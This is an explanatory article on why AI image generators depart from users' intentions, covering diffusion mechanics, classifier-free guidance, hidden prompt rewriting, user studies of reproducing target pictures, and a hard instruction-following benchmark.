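# Why AI-generated images miss what their creators intended, and how much correction they need

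## How a prompt becomes a picture, and where the intention can be lost

An image generator is a model that makes or changes pictures using text, other images, or both. The text a person gives it is the prompt. Generators reached the general public in 2022, and by November 2026 people were making 4 billion images a week with one company's products, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

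Most people who write a prompt want something fairly particular. Their intention is what they want the picture to show and how they want it to look, whether or not they have written it down. The generated picture often departs from that intention. The departure can start at several points in the process, which are easiest to see by following the prompt "a red cup to the left of a blue book, morning light" from start to finish.

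### From words to pixels

Most current generators derive from the design described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). The design has a text encoder, a network that removes noise, and a decoder that produces pixels.

The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. Early systems used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Later ones added T5, a larger language model, and recent ones use the internal states of a full chat model. For instance, *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) pairs an image network of 3.8 billion parameters with a language model of 20 billion.

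A good encoder includes context in each word's vector, so the vector for "red" also encodes that the cup is the red thing. Image networks seem to make little use of this context. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) replaced each token's vector with an average of its vectors from unrelated sentences that had the same word in the same position. This removed the context and left only the word's meaning and position. Three image generators made pictures about as good, and about as faithful to the prompt, with these vectors as with the originals. So the image network itself has to infer from word order that the cup is red and the book is blue.

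Generation then starts from a grid of random numbers. The grid represents the picture in compressed form. In *Lens*, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels corresponds to 1,024 positions, each covering a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. A whole number called the seed determines the random numbers, so the same seed with the same prompt and settings gives the same picture.

The person who asks for the cup rarely chooses the noise, but it determines a good deal of the picture. Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, found that the seed, which sets the noise, influences where objects appear. They asked Stable Diffusion 2.1, now an old model, for four objects of various kinds and made 480 pictures with each seed. The best of five seeds gave the right number of objects 41.0% of the time and the worst 28.3%. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025)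 found that a new seed altered the compressed picture about four times as much as changing one style word did, with a median squared error of roughly 1 against 0.25.

In newer models, changing the seed tends to change the picture less. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (Bhat, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) shows the widely used FLUX.1-dev repeatedly producing nearly the same picture for "a portrait photo of a woman". If the first cup is the wrong sort, the next ten tries with such a model will probably show the same sort.

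The network's job is to turn the noise into a picture by steps. In training, developers blend a compressed picture $x_0$ with noise $x_1$ in some proportion $t$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

The network learns to use the blend and the caption to predict $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from picture to noise. To generate a picture, it starts with pure noise at $t=1$ and repeatedly takes a small step against the predicted direction. *Lens* takes 20 steps. Older diffusion models predict the noise itself, but the procedure is much the same.

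The words enter at every step, through attention. In the form Rombach and colleagues used, this is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$ holds a query vector for each position in the picture, $K$ and $V$ hold a key and a value for each token, and $d$ is the number of entries in each query vector. The softmax turns the match between queries and keys into weights that sum to one. A position on the left of the canvas may draw mostly on "red" and "cup", while a position on the right may draw mostly on "blue" and "book".

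Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained small generators from scratch on pictures of two coloured shapes, then examined how they turned phrases like "to the left of" into positions on the canvas. In the version that used random vectors for words, this depended mostly on one attention component. It was active from the first step, before any recognisable image had formed, and produced a gradient across the canvas that marked where the first object should go. Switching it off cut accuracy on spatial relations from 67% to 33%. The models also learned position last, after colour, shape, and which colour belongs to which shape. If real generators behave similarly, "to the left of" is the part of the cup prompt most likely to fail, and the error happens early, so the later steps add detail to a cup that is already in the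 wrong place.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the text encoder is the bottleneck for such relations, because their version with T5 relied on context packed into a single token and failed when they added a filler word to the prompt. This fits poorly with Spingarn and colleagues' finding that generators hardly need the context. Wang and colleagues used toy models of squares and circles, while Spingarn and colleagues tested working generators, so the latter's finding is probably the better guide to the pictures people actually make.

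After the last step, a decoder turns the grid into pixels in one pass. Rombach and colleagues designed the compression to drop only detail the eye would hardly notice, so decoding should lose little of the intention.

### Guidance

Left to itself, a network of this kind follows the prompt rather loosely. The usual remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they hid the label from the network at random, some of the time, so that one network learned to make predictions both with it and without it. At each step of generation they combined the two:

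$$\tilde{\epsilon}(z,c) = (1+w)\,\epsilon(z,c) - w\,\epsilon(z)$$

The term $\epsilon(z,c)$ is the prediction for the noisy picture $z$ given the condition $c$ (here, the prompt), $\epsilon(z)$ is the prediction without it, and $w$ is the guidance weight. Rearranged, with $s = 1+w$, the same formula reads

$$\tilde{\epsilon}(z,c) = \epsilon(z) + s\,[\epsilon(z,c) - \epsilon(z)]$$

The two conventions cause some confusion because, as *Can Diffusion Model Conditionally Generate Astrophysical Images?* (2023) notes, "no extra guidance" is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. *Lens* defaults to 5.0 in the second convention ($s=5$), which is $w=4$ in the first. Suppose the network predicts 0.50 for one number in the grid without the prompt and 0.60 with it. Guidance at $s=5$ gives 0.50 + 5 × 0.10 = 1.00, well above either prediction.

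Stronger guidance makes pictures show their subject more plainly but reduces their variety. Ho and Salimans measured both effects on small pictures of labelled objects. Raising $w$ from 0 to 4 increased the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier can label the pictures with confidence, from about 54 to 260. Over the same range FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures, rose from 1.8 to 26.2, where lower is better. FID was best at a weight of 0.1. Strongly guided pictures also had saturated colours. Guidance requires running the network twice at every step.

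In the cup example, more guidance should make the red stronger and the book easier to recognize. Guidance amplifies the difference the prompt makes to the network's prediction, so it can't supply anything the creator wanted but didn't put in the prompt. If the network has applied "left" incorrectly, guidance may amplify that mistake too.

### When a language model comes first

Systems from 2026 rely more on language models than the 2021 design did. In addition to the stronger text encoder already described, they use a language model to rewrite the prompt before it reaches the generator, a step *Lens* calls standard practice. The captions used to train *Lens* average 109 words, while the cup prompt has twelve, so a "reasoner" (GPT-5.5 by default) expands a short or vague request into the kind of detailed description the image network learned from. Most of the words that reach the network are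 then not the person's own, and the added details bring the picture closer to the intention only where they happen to match it.

Some systems can also both make and edit pictures. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) combines an instruction reasoner, an encoder that takes in both text and images, and a diffusion transformer (the current type of denoising network). If the user supplies a reference picture, the system treats the request as an edit. Otherwise, it makes a new picture. Chat products build image-making into the chat model itself. *AI Image Generation*, Ball's personal guide based on experiments with several companies' models, describes these newer models as planning an image much as a chat model plans a sentence. Users of these products can refer back to the conversation and to the last picture in their requests.

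### Five sources of mismatch

The picture of the cup can be wrong in five ways, which need different remedies.

The prompt may have left out something the person cares about, so the model filled it in, which is called *underspecification*. The twelve-word prompt doesn't specify whether the cup is enamel or porcelain, whether the book is open, how high the camera is, or what is on the table. If the person was thinking of a chipped enamel mug and gets a porcelain teacup, the model has still followed the prompt.

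An *instruction failure* occurs when the model gets wrong something the prompt states. If the prompt asks for a red cup to the left of a blue book, the model might put the cup on the right or swap the colors.

*Default taste* is the look a model tends towards because developers trained it on average human preferences, often using a reward model, which is trained on human ratings to score pictures. A prompt for morning light may well produce a golden glow and steam curling off a cup. Ball thinks this look has replaced bad hands and garbled lettering as the sign that a picture is AI-generated: "Too much glow, too much drama and nothing allowed to be plain." Default taste fills the gaps in a vague prompt, but it can also work against a precise one, for example when someone asks for flat grey light and gets the glow anyway.

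Then the person asks for a green cup instead of a red one. The cup turns green, but the book has a new title and the shadow has moved. An *unrequested change* like this alters parts of the picture the person wanted to keep. It happens only in editing, because it requires an existing picture. OpenAI advertises its November 2026 release partly on keeping characters, products and brand details consistent through edits, so customers evidently still care about the problem.

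With an *unformed intention*, the person has no finished picture in mind for the result to miss. Someone types "morning light" without having decided between low orange sun and pale haze, sees the sun, and discovers a preference for haze. *ToMigo* (Hegemann, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI tools for graphic design, treats this as normal in design work, where the designer starts from a vague goal, such as a "calm" visual identity, and refines it while trying out colours and layouts. An unformed intention need not be a defect. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) cites an early study in which artists who handled and rearranged objects before drawing them in a still life produced work that experts judged more original.

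In practice the sources mix, and you can't always tell them apart from the picture alone. A porcelain teacup is underspecification if the person didn't think to write "enamel mug", instruction failure if they did write it, and unformed intention if they had no view on cups until they saw one.

Subramonyam and colleagues identify three gaps that people face when they write with the help of language models. The *capability gap* is the difficulty of working out how a task should be done, in enough detail for a model to do it. The *instruction gap* is the difficulty of expressing an intention in a prompt so that the model interprets it correctly. The *intentionality gap* occurs when someone states only a goal, skips the planning, and then has no clear standard for judging the output. Hegemann and colleagues, including Subramonyam, apply these three gaps to visual design.

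These gaps only partly match the five sources. Unformed intention corresponds closely to the intentionality gap. Underspecification falls under the instruction gap when the person knows the detail but omits it, and under the capability gap when the knowledge is tacit, as when a photographer would move the lamp but couldn't say why. The other three sources don't properly fit any of the gaps, because the gaps describe difficulties in a person's thinking. Someone can have a clear intention, write it down perfectly, and still get an image with the cup on the wrong side. At most, the instruction gap covers their inability to foresee that error.

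A formula from Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, helps to keep the person's part and the model's part separate. They write the best possible prompt as

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[U_{\theta^*}(y)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the generator, $y$ a picture it makes from prompt $x$, and $U_{\theta^*}(y)$ the degree to which that picture satisfies the person's hidden intention $\theta^*$. The distance between the prompt someone actually wrote and $x^*$ is what better wording could recover. Whatever dissatisfaction remains at $x^*$ is beyond the reach of wording with that model. The formula takes for granted that $\theta^*$ exists and holds still, which is just what an unformed intention does not do.

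### How researchers measure mismatch

Since an intention is in somebody's head, every measure has to put something else in its place.

The cheapest substitute is similarity between embeddings. A model such as CLIP turns a picture into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors says how alike the pictures are:

$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

If the person has a target picture, researchers can compare the result with it directly. If not, they can compare the result with the prompt using CLIP, which represents text and pictures in the same space. But earlier studies that Spingarn and colleagues review found CLIP largely insensitive to word order and to relations between objects, so a picture with the cup on the wrong side of the book may score almost as well as one with it on the correct side. Researchers also can't tell from a single score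 which differences the person would mind.

Checklist tests such as GenEval, a standard benchmark, are stricter. GenEval has 553 prompts built from templates, and object detectors and classifiers check whether the requested things are present in the right number, colour and position. On this test *Lens* reports 0.930 for its own model and 0.660 for FLUX.1-dev. GenEval would catch the misplaced cup, but it would not measure the morning light or anything else that can't be judged with a yes or a no. In one round of *Lens*'s training, an AI model rewarded its pictures according to lists of checks, on prompts about attributes, counts, colours and spatial relations. GenEval tests much the same things, so a high score may be weaker evidence of how well the model handles other kinds of request.

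Human ratings are the only measure that can come from the person who had the intention. Wen and colleagues had 128 people make pictures of their own choosing. The participants rated the results 19.8% closer to what they had intended when the system first asked them to choose between example images than when they wrote prompts unaided. But Subramonyam and colleagues warn that users fixate on the first output they see and then make small refinements around it. A high rating may therefore mean that the picture came closer to the original intention, or that the user's intention changed to match the picture. Outside raters avoid this problem, but they can judge the result only against the prompt or a target picture.

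AI judges replace outside raters when there are too many pictures for people to look at. Li and colleagues asked a vision-language model questions such as "How many apples are in the image?" about some 30,000 pictures. Spingarn and colleagues had a judge compare pairs of pictures blind, allowing "no clear preference" as an answer, then repeated the comparisons with a second judge to see whether the two agreed. Agreement is reassuring, but two models can make the same mistakes. Like an outside rater, an AI judge shown only the twelve-word prompt and the porcelain teacup has no grounds for objecting to the picture.

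### Three kinds of corrective work

When the picture is wrong, the person can prompt again. A round is one cycle of prompting or editing, looking at the result and trying again. *Lens* takes about three seconds to make a picture on one data-centre chip, so nearly all the time in a round is spent by the person looking, deciding what is wrong and finding words for it. Another round works well for underspecification, because the person can add the missing detail to the prompt. For instruction failure, the result depends more on chance. When the intention is unformed, the person uses the rounds to form it, so a count of rounds overstates the amount of correction.

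Post-editing means changing the generated picture, usually by hand in other software. The person can cut out the cup and put it where it belongs without relying on a model to interpret "left" correctly. This takes skill, and one small correction can require others. After moving the cup, the person also has to paint in the patch of table it covered and move its shadow.

Fine-tuning changes the model instead of the picture, by training it further on chosen images. To improve counting, Li and colleagues generated pictures from seeds that tended to give the right number of objects, then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them, which raised its accuracy from 37.5% to 48.5%. An artist would more likely fine-tune on pictures of one particular cup, so that the model can draw it again. The work comes before the first usable picture, so it is less worthwhile for a single image than for forty images of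 the same cup.

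## Reproducing a given picture with words alone

Researchers can't see the picture in someone's head, so they show the person a finished picture, ask them to copy it as closely as possible using only prompts, and measure how close the copy comes. The task is artificial, because few people need a generator to remake a picture they already have. But the target stays fixed while the person works, and whoever judges the result can see it too.

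### An experiment with DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, gave this task to 1,893 people recruited online. The experiment ran in December 2023 on two OpenAI generators, DALL-E 2 and its successor DALL-E 3. Both are long out of date, so the scores don't show how well today's models perform. The researchers' method for separating the model's contribution from the person's is still useful.

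Each participant got one of the 15 targets, which were business images, graphic designs and architectural photographs. Participants had 25 minutes and had to submit at least ten prompts. Everyone earned $4, and the top fifth earned another $8. The generator did not retain earlier attempts, so every prompt had to describe the whole picture again. Many participants missed this at first and wrote second prompts that referred back to their first, and the average score dipped on that attempt.

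Chance decided which of three systems each participant used, and the researchers didn't tell them which they had:

- DALL-E 2, which worked directly from the participant's prompt.
- DALL-E 3 as OpenAI supplied it, in which the language model GPT-4 rewrote the prompt out of the user's sight before the image model received it.
- DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction in front of each prompt, telling GPT-4 to leave the wording alone.

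The score was the cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the copy and the target. To reduce the effect of chance, the researchers made ten pictures from each prompt and averaged the scores.

People using DALL-E 3 with the hidden instruction scored on average 0.0164 (0.19 standard deviations) higher than people using DALL-E 2. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random DALL-E 3 attempt would beat a random DALL-E 2 attempt at the same target only about 55% of the time.

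One target, a woman with a shopping basket, illustrates the size of the gain. The researchers chose three copies, each about 0.0164 closer to the target than the next. The prompt for the closest mentioned her blond hair, surgical mask, black gloves, white T-shirt and red basket. The prompt for the furthest asked for a stock photo of a woman holding groceries "during the pandemic" and specified only the gloves. The difference between a vague description of the woman and a fairly full one was therefore about two steps of 0.0164.

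### Better model or better prompts

People using DALL-E 3 also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. The share of nouns and adjectives was almost the same, so the extra words were probably description rather than padding. They reused more of their previous prompt from one attempt to the next.

The researchers ran the prompts from DALL-E 2 users through DALL-E 3. The same words scored 0.0084 higher on the better model, which is 51% of the total gain. Prompts that people had written while using DALL-E 3 scored a further 0.0079 higher on that model, which accounts for the rest, though the statistical evidence for this part is weaker (p = 0.024). When the researchers ran these more detailed prompts through DALL-E 2, they found no detectable benefit over the prompts its own users had written.

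The better model helped weak performers somewhat more than strong ones. The benefit from adapting prompts did not vary detectably with skill.

This even split may be specific to copying. The journal version of *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, which Jahani and colleagues published in April 2026, adds a second, open-ended task and brings the number of participants to 3,750. On that task, the improvement came mainly from the model. That makes sense, since a person who would accept many different pictures has less need to learn how to describe one.

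### What hidden rewriting cost

Participants whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote freely still did better than DALL-E 2 users, but by 0.0069 instead of the 0.0164 seen without rewriting. Rewriting had removed 58% of the gain (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). Jahani and colleagues read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added extraneous details or subtly changed the meaning. GPT-4 had no access to the target image, so it could only guess at details a participant left out, such as the colour of the basket.

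The 58% probably understates the damage, because the hidden instruction often failed. GPT-4 still changed 59% of the prompts it was supposed to leave alone. On a scale where 100 means identical wording, the similarity between originals and rewrites averaged 77 with the instruction and 44 without it. The experiment therefore compared heavy rewriting with lighter rewriting, rather than with no rewriting at all.

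Hidden rewriting also makes it harder to learn from a bad result. Someone who adds "matte" and gets a glossy surface can't tell whether the image model ignored the word or the rewriter dropped it.

*Boogu-Image-0.1* reports that many prompt rewriters produce very long prompts with invented details that drift from what the user meant. Its own rewriter first works out what the user wants, then tries to keep its additions in proportion. The paper reports substantial gains with lettering, where users often write something like "add a title" without giving the words.

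*Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) attributes the over-guessing to a lack of visual grounding. Its method generates a picture from the user's original prompt, then has a language model expand the prompt using that picture as a guide. This may well prevent implausible additions, but the picture comes from the same incomplete prompt, so it can't reveal what the user left out.

Rewriting can nevertheless raise scores on benchmarks, which check only what their prompts state, as the next section describes.

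### How much effort is worth spending

Jahani and colleagues also offer a simple theory of how much work a person will put into prompting. They write the quality of the copy as

$$Q = 1 - e^{-\theta s x}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's capacity, $s$ the person's skill (both between 0 and 1) and $x$ the effort spent on prompts. Quality approaches 1, a perfect copy, but each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. Every unit costs the person $k$, in time or concentration, so the person chooses $x$ to maximise

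$$U = 1 - e^{-\theta s x} - kx$$

The best point to stop is where one more unit of effort would add exactly as much quality as it costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\theta s\,e^{-\theta s x} = k$, and solving for $x$ gives

$$x^* = \frac{1}{\theta s}\ln\!\left(\frac{\theta s}{k}\right), \qquad Q^* = 1 - \frac{k}{\theta s}$$

This holds when $\theta s$ is greater than $k$. Otherwise, even the first unit of effort isn't worthwhile. Because $k$ is positive, $Q^*$ is below 1, so a sensible person stops before the copy is perfect.

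The researchers go on to say that best effort rises with the model's capacity, which would explain why DALL-E 3 users wrote more. Their formula supports this only over a narrow range. Write $a$ for $\theta s$, and the slope of best effort is

$$\frac{dx^*}{da} = \frac{1 - \ln(a/k)}{a^2}$$

which is positive only while $a$ is less than $e \cdot k$, or about 2.72 times the cost of effort. Beyond that, a better model means less effort.

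Suppose $k = 0.05$, so that the turning point is at about 0.136. If $\theta s$ rises from 0.06 to 0.12, best effort rises from 3.0 to 7.3, as the researchers say. If $\theta s$ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, best effort falls from 6.9 to 5.2, while quality still rises from 0.75 to 0.875. With unchanged effort, quality would have risen by 0.1875, to about 0.94. Working less reduces that gain by 0.0625.

In the researchers' appendix, the expression they derive for the benefit of adapting prompts also turns negative at exactly this point. They argue that the cost of effort in their task is close to zero, and a small $k$ puts almost everyone past the turning point. But adapting prompts helped in the experiment, so the formula doesn't account for the main finding.

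The formula may fit poorly because $x$ measures only the amount of effort. DALL-E 3 could use details that made no difference to DALL-E 2, so switching models may have changed which words were worth writing. The pay scheme also didn't match the theory, because everyone had to make ten attempts and the bonus went to the top fifth. The formula may fit better where people can stop when they like, and a later section describes illustrators who stopped early.

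### Targets the model has already drawn

The DALL-E experiment's results are ambiguous because its targets came from stock-image sites, and the generator might have been unable to draw some of them whatever anyone wrote. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* by taking each target from the model that the participant was about to use.

They start from the value $r$ that a person places on a picture. Let $r_X^*$ be the value of the best picture imaginable, $r_S^*$ the value of the best picture the model can make, and $r(h)$ the value of the picture the person ends up with. Then

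$$r_X^* - r(h) = (r_X^* - r_S^*) + (r_S^* - r(h))$$

The researchers call the loss due to the model's limits, $r_X^* - r_S^*$, the producibility gap. They call the loss due to the person's failure to get the best picture the model can make, $r_S^* - r(h)$, the steerability gap. When the target is a picture the model has just produced, the producibility gap is zero, so any shortfall comes from steering.

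The study covered ten generators, including DALL-E 2 and 3, several versions of Stable Diffusion, and two Flux models. The researchers made each target picture by giving one of the models a caption from a public dataset. They then showed the picture, without the caption, to a participant, who had five attempts to reproduce it with the same model. In all, 277 people worked on 554 targets, and other people judged the copies.

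The judges said that if they had been trying to make the target, they would have been unsatisfied with 60% of the copies and very satisfied with 10%. More attempts helped only a little. The fifth copy was closer to the target than the first in 62% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The figure ranged from 51% for one version of Stable Diffusion 3 to 74% for Luma Labs' Photon-flash.

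Judges also compared each prompt with the target and with the picture the model had made from that prompt. They thought a participant's first prompt described the target better in 54% of cases. That is only weak evidence of instruction failure, since an even split could mean that the prompt was vague enough to fit both pictures equally well. By the fifth prompt, this rose to 62%. Participants had presumably added details of the target by then, and the model had failed to draw some of them, although it had drawn them before.

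People's best copies were 23% closer to the target than their first ones, according to DreamSim, a similarity measure trained to match human judgments. To see how much of this was learning, Vafa and colleagues had GPT-4o write variations on people's first prompts without seeing the target or any of the pictures. With the same number of attempts, the best of these variations achieved 52% of the improvement that people achieved. With 20 variations, the best achieved 87%. So about half of people's improvement may come from having more pictures to choose from. A user couldn't leave the whole job to a model that can't see the target, because someone who knows the target still has to pick the best picture.

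People do learn something with practice. In the DALL-E experiment, where averaging over ten pictures removed much of the luck, scores rose by about 0.002 per attempt with DALL-E 3 and half as much with DALL-E 2. Over ten attempts with DALL-E 3, this adds up to slightly more than the average gain from using DALL-E 3 instead of DALL-E 2.

Some of the shortfall comes from the seed rather than the wording. The participants didn't know which seed had produced the target, so even the original caption would probably have given them a somewhat different picture. In a separate test with one Stable Diffusion model, copies came closer when the researchers restricted the target and all the attempts to a single seed, but this also reduced the range of pictures the model could make. Letting people choose their own seeds made no significant difference, understandably, since they had no way to find the right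 one.

### Steering with pictures

Vafa and colleagues then tried a method in which people write only one prompt. The system makes a picture from it and offers two variations. The person picks one of them or keeps the current picture, and the system offers two more, for four rounds in all.

The variations come from changing the noise. If $z$ is the noise behind the current picture and $\epsilon$ is fresh noise, the new noise is

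$$z' = \frac{(1-s)\,z + s\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{(1-s)^2 + s^2}}$$

where $s$ here is the size of the change. A small $s$ gives a close relative of the current picture, and $s = 1$ starts again from new noise. The denominator keeps the overall strength of the noise the same. In one version of the method, the researchers used reinforcement learning to choose $s$ for each round. They trained it on 60,000 simulated sessions with an artificial user that always picked whatever was closest to the target.

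They tested the methods on 500 people using Stable Diffusion 1.4, a small model from 2022. Some targets came from ordinary captions, and others were geometric tile patterns, which are hard to describe. The table shows the average increase in DreamSim similarity to the target from the first picture to the last, and how often the last picture was closer to the target than the first.

| Method | Ordinary captions: gain | Closer | Tile patterns: gain | Closer |
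|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 54.7% | 0.029 | 56.2% |
| Choosing between pictures | 0.040 | 62.0% | 0.053 | 66.8% |
| Choosing, with trained step sizes | 0.053 | 74.2% | 0.072 | 70.7% |

With trained step sizes, choosing pictures improved results more than twice as much as rewriting the prompt, even though participants saw only two suggestions per round and couldn't go back and edit the prompt.

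The comparison is slightly biased towards pictures. A person who disliked both suggestions could keep the current picture, while a person rewriting a prompt could easily finish with something worse than an earlier attempt. DreamSim also both guided the artificial user in training and scored the results, which may favour the trained version. But the untrained version also beat rewriting, and by a wide margin on the tile patterns. People could evidently recognise a pattern closer to the target even when they struggled to describe it.

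### Artists and laypeople

Visual training might help people describe a picture. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 professional artists, who averaged 22 years in visual art, with 49 laypeople of similar education and language background. An artist on the research team had made the reference pictures with SDXL Turbo, the same fast generator that the participants used, so the model could produce these targets too.

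Participants copied four pictures. For each one, they had two minutes to write a single prompt of up to 30 words, which they could not revise. The generator made four images from the prompt, and the participant chose the best.

The artists' copies were closer to the targets than laypeople's by 0.03 in CLIP similarity (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.04), after allowing for the artists' greater experience with AI tools. The artists also did slightly better at making a picture as unlike the reference as possible from a fixed opening phrase. Their advantage in both tasks came from their prompts. They were no better than laypeople at choosing among the four results, but the results were usually so alike that the choice made little difference.

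Artists more often named a style, and naming one tended to improve the result. Describing particular objects was riskier, because a wrong description could make the picture less like the target. Practice with AI may matter less than expected. In the DALL-E experiment, people who used generative AI more tended to do worse, as did frequent programmers, while those who used critical thinking in their jobs tended to do better.

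The researchers also gave the reference pictures to GPT-4o and had it write prompts under the same word limit. Its copies were about as close to the originals as the artists' and closer than the laypeople's, but people made the best individual copies. GPT-4o's prompts averaged 201 characters, compared with 116 for artists and 103 for laypeople.

A language model can describe a picture about as well as a professional artist when it can see the picture, but GPT-4 as a rewriter had only the participant's words, which helps explain why hidden rewriting did harm. Even captions from a model that sees the target may leave room for improvement. In *Enhancing AI Image-Generation*, Xie and Chen had 11 people, mostly experienced with image tools, correct AI-written captions of 12 artworks. Raters found that the corrected captions produced the closer copy for 9 of the 12. The study is small, and its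 participants could look at the results and revise, which the captioning model couldn't.

### A system that asks before it draws

Outside an experiment, there is usually no target picture to show the model, so a system that needs more information than the prompt gives has to ask the user. Adaptive Prompt Elicitation, which Wen and colleagues presented in March 2026, does this with example pictures. If someone types "an app icon for hiking", the system might ask what the main element should be and show a mountain, a backpack, boots and a trail. The person clicks on one, and the system adds the answer to a visible list of requirements, which the person can also edit.

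A language model proposes the features worth asking about. To choose among them, the system estimates how likely the person is to want each option and calculates

$$\text{gain} = -\alpha \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the estimated probability of option $i$ and $\alpha$ is how much the feature matters to the final picture. The sum (with its minus sign) is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If two options are equally likely, it is 0.69. If the system is already 90% sure of the answer, it is only 0.33, and the question is less worth asking. The example pictures for a question share one seed and differ only in the wording for that feature, so the person can see what the choice would change. When the person is ready, a language model turns the list into a prompt.

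The researchers first tested the system on 29 professional design tasks, with a language model playing the user. Rewriting the original request without asking any questions raised the average DreamSim similarity to the reference pictures only from 0.554 to 0.557. Asking questions raised it to 0.611 when a language model chose them unaided, and to 0.621 with the formula. All these averages are highly uncertain, but most of the benefit seems to come from asking questions, and little from the formula.

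The 128 people in the later test had up to 15 minutes each. Besides rating their pictures higher, the half who answered questions needed fewer attempts to get a satisfactory one, an average of 4.88 compared with 8.06 for the other half. The two groups did not differ significantly in how demanding they found the work.

Participants made fewer attempts but may not have done less work, because the system mostly replaced writing with looking at pictures and choosing among them. The count of attempts leaves out the questions they answered. The logs contain 676 answers from 64 people, or between ten and eleven each, and every question meant looking at several more pictures. Participants considered only about half of the questions useful, and some wanted to skip a question or go back.

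The questions also affected what people wanted. One participant wrote, "The question about lighting made me realize I cared about that." Another began with a 21-word description of a bedroom and finished with a 160-word prompt that added pastel murals, pop art and lights under the furniture. At least some of these preferences seem to have formed as people answered the questions.

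## Requests with exact counts, positions and text

If a creator requests a picture of 37 red sweets, anyone can check the result by counting, without knowing what the creator had in mind. Researchers can therefore measure instruction failure more directly than the other sources of mismatch. The best generators of late 2026 follow most simple instructions but still fail many demanding ones. Reported failure rates depend heavily on how researchers chose the prompts.

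### An exam built from hard prompts

In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) collected 801 prompts that are difficult for the best generators. They began by writing prompts that OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 typically failed. One specified exactly 37 red M&M's scattered on a wooden table, and both GPT-Image-2 and ByteDance's Seedream got it wrong. The researchers gave these examples to an agent running on the language model Claude Opus 5, which proposed about 1,600 tasks. They then tested tasks on five generators and kept a task only if fewer than three of the five got full marks and their average score was below 35 out of 100, or below 60 with at least one zero.

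A typical prompt asks for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. Generators produce convincing light and textures but usually point the needle somewhere else. Most prompts are much longer, with a median of 169 words.

The scores are therefore low partly because of how the tasks were selected. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the selection may also have affected the ranking, because it removed tasks that the five generators did well on. Those five included Google's Nano Banana 2 but not Nano Banana Pro, which came first in the final test.

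### Scoring one prompt

Hu and colleagues turn each prompt into a checklist of easy and hard questions. For a prompt requesting 23 dice that sum to 131, the easy questions include whether the picture shows many dice and whether their top faces are clearly visible. The hard questions are whether there are 23 dice and whether they sum to 131. A picture that fails any easy question scores zero.

A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, draws a box around each die, checks the box and reads the number. An ordinary program then counts the boxes and adds up the numbers. On 117 questions of this kind, the model agreed with people 68.4% of the time when it answered directly and 91.5% when it marked its evidence on the picture first.

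Suppose a generator draws 22 dice that sum to 131. The image passes the easy questions and one of the two hard ones. Its strict score is 0, because strict scoring gives 100 only when an image passes every hard question. Its relaxed score is the weight of the hard question it passed, which would be 50 if the two had equal weight.

Other checklist methods would treat the same picture more kindly. Soft-TIFA, which Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama (2026), in *LogicVal*, compare with a method of their own, averages the probabilities that a judge model gives to the correct answers. If those were 0.99 and 0.97 for the easy questions, 0.10 for the number of dice and 0.90 for the sum, the arithmetic and geometric means would be

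$$\frac{0.99+0.97+0.10+0.90}{4} = 0.74, \qquad (0.99 \times 0.97 \times 0.10 \times 0.90)^{1/4} \approx 0.54$$

A picture with one die missing can score 0, 50, 54 or 74 out of 100, depending on the scoring method. The strict score suits someone who needs exactly 23 dice, but someone who can paint in the missing die might prefer one of the others.

### Where the best generators fail

Nano Banana Pro scored highest of any image generator, with 23.9 on the strict measure and 40.0 on the relaxed one. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9 and 29.6, and Seedream 5.0 Pro scored 15.1 and 28.4. No open-weights generator scored above 3.5 on the strict measure. The test predates OpenAI's November release.

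The table gives strict scores by category, with Nano Banana Pro's relaxed scores in brackets. The last column gives GPT-Image-2.5's results after a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the prompts.

| Category | Example | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Twelve lines, each ending in "-ation" | 41.5 (55.8) | 30.4 | 62.2 |
| Hidden calculation | 23 dice that sum to 131 | 38.1 (56.0) | 6.5 | 55.8 |
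| Contrary to expectation | A losing team celebrates | 27.8 (39.3) | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Symbols | A molecule drawn from its formula | 25.6 (38.6) | 20.5 | 30.4 |
| Long-range consistency | The same clothes in every comic panel | 24.4 (43.2) | 9.8 | 27.2 |
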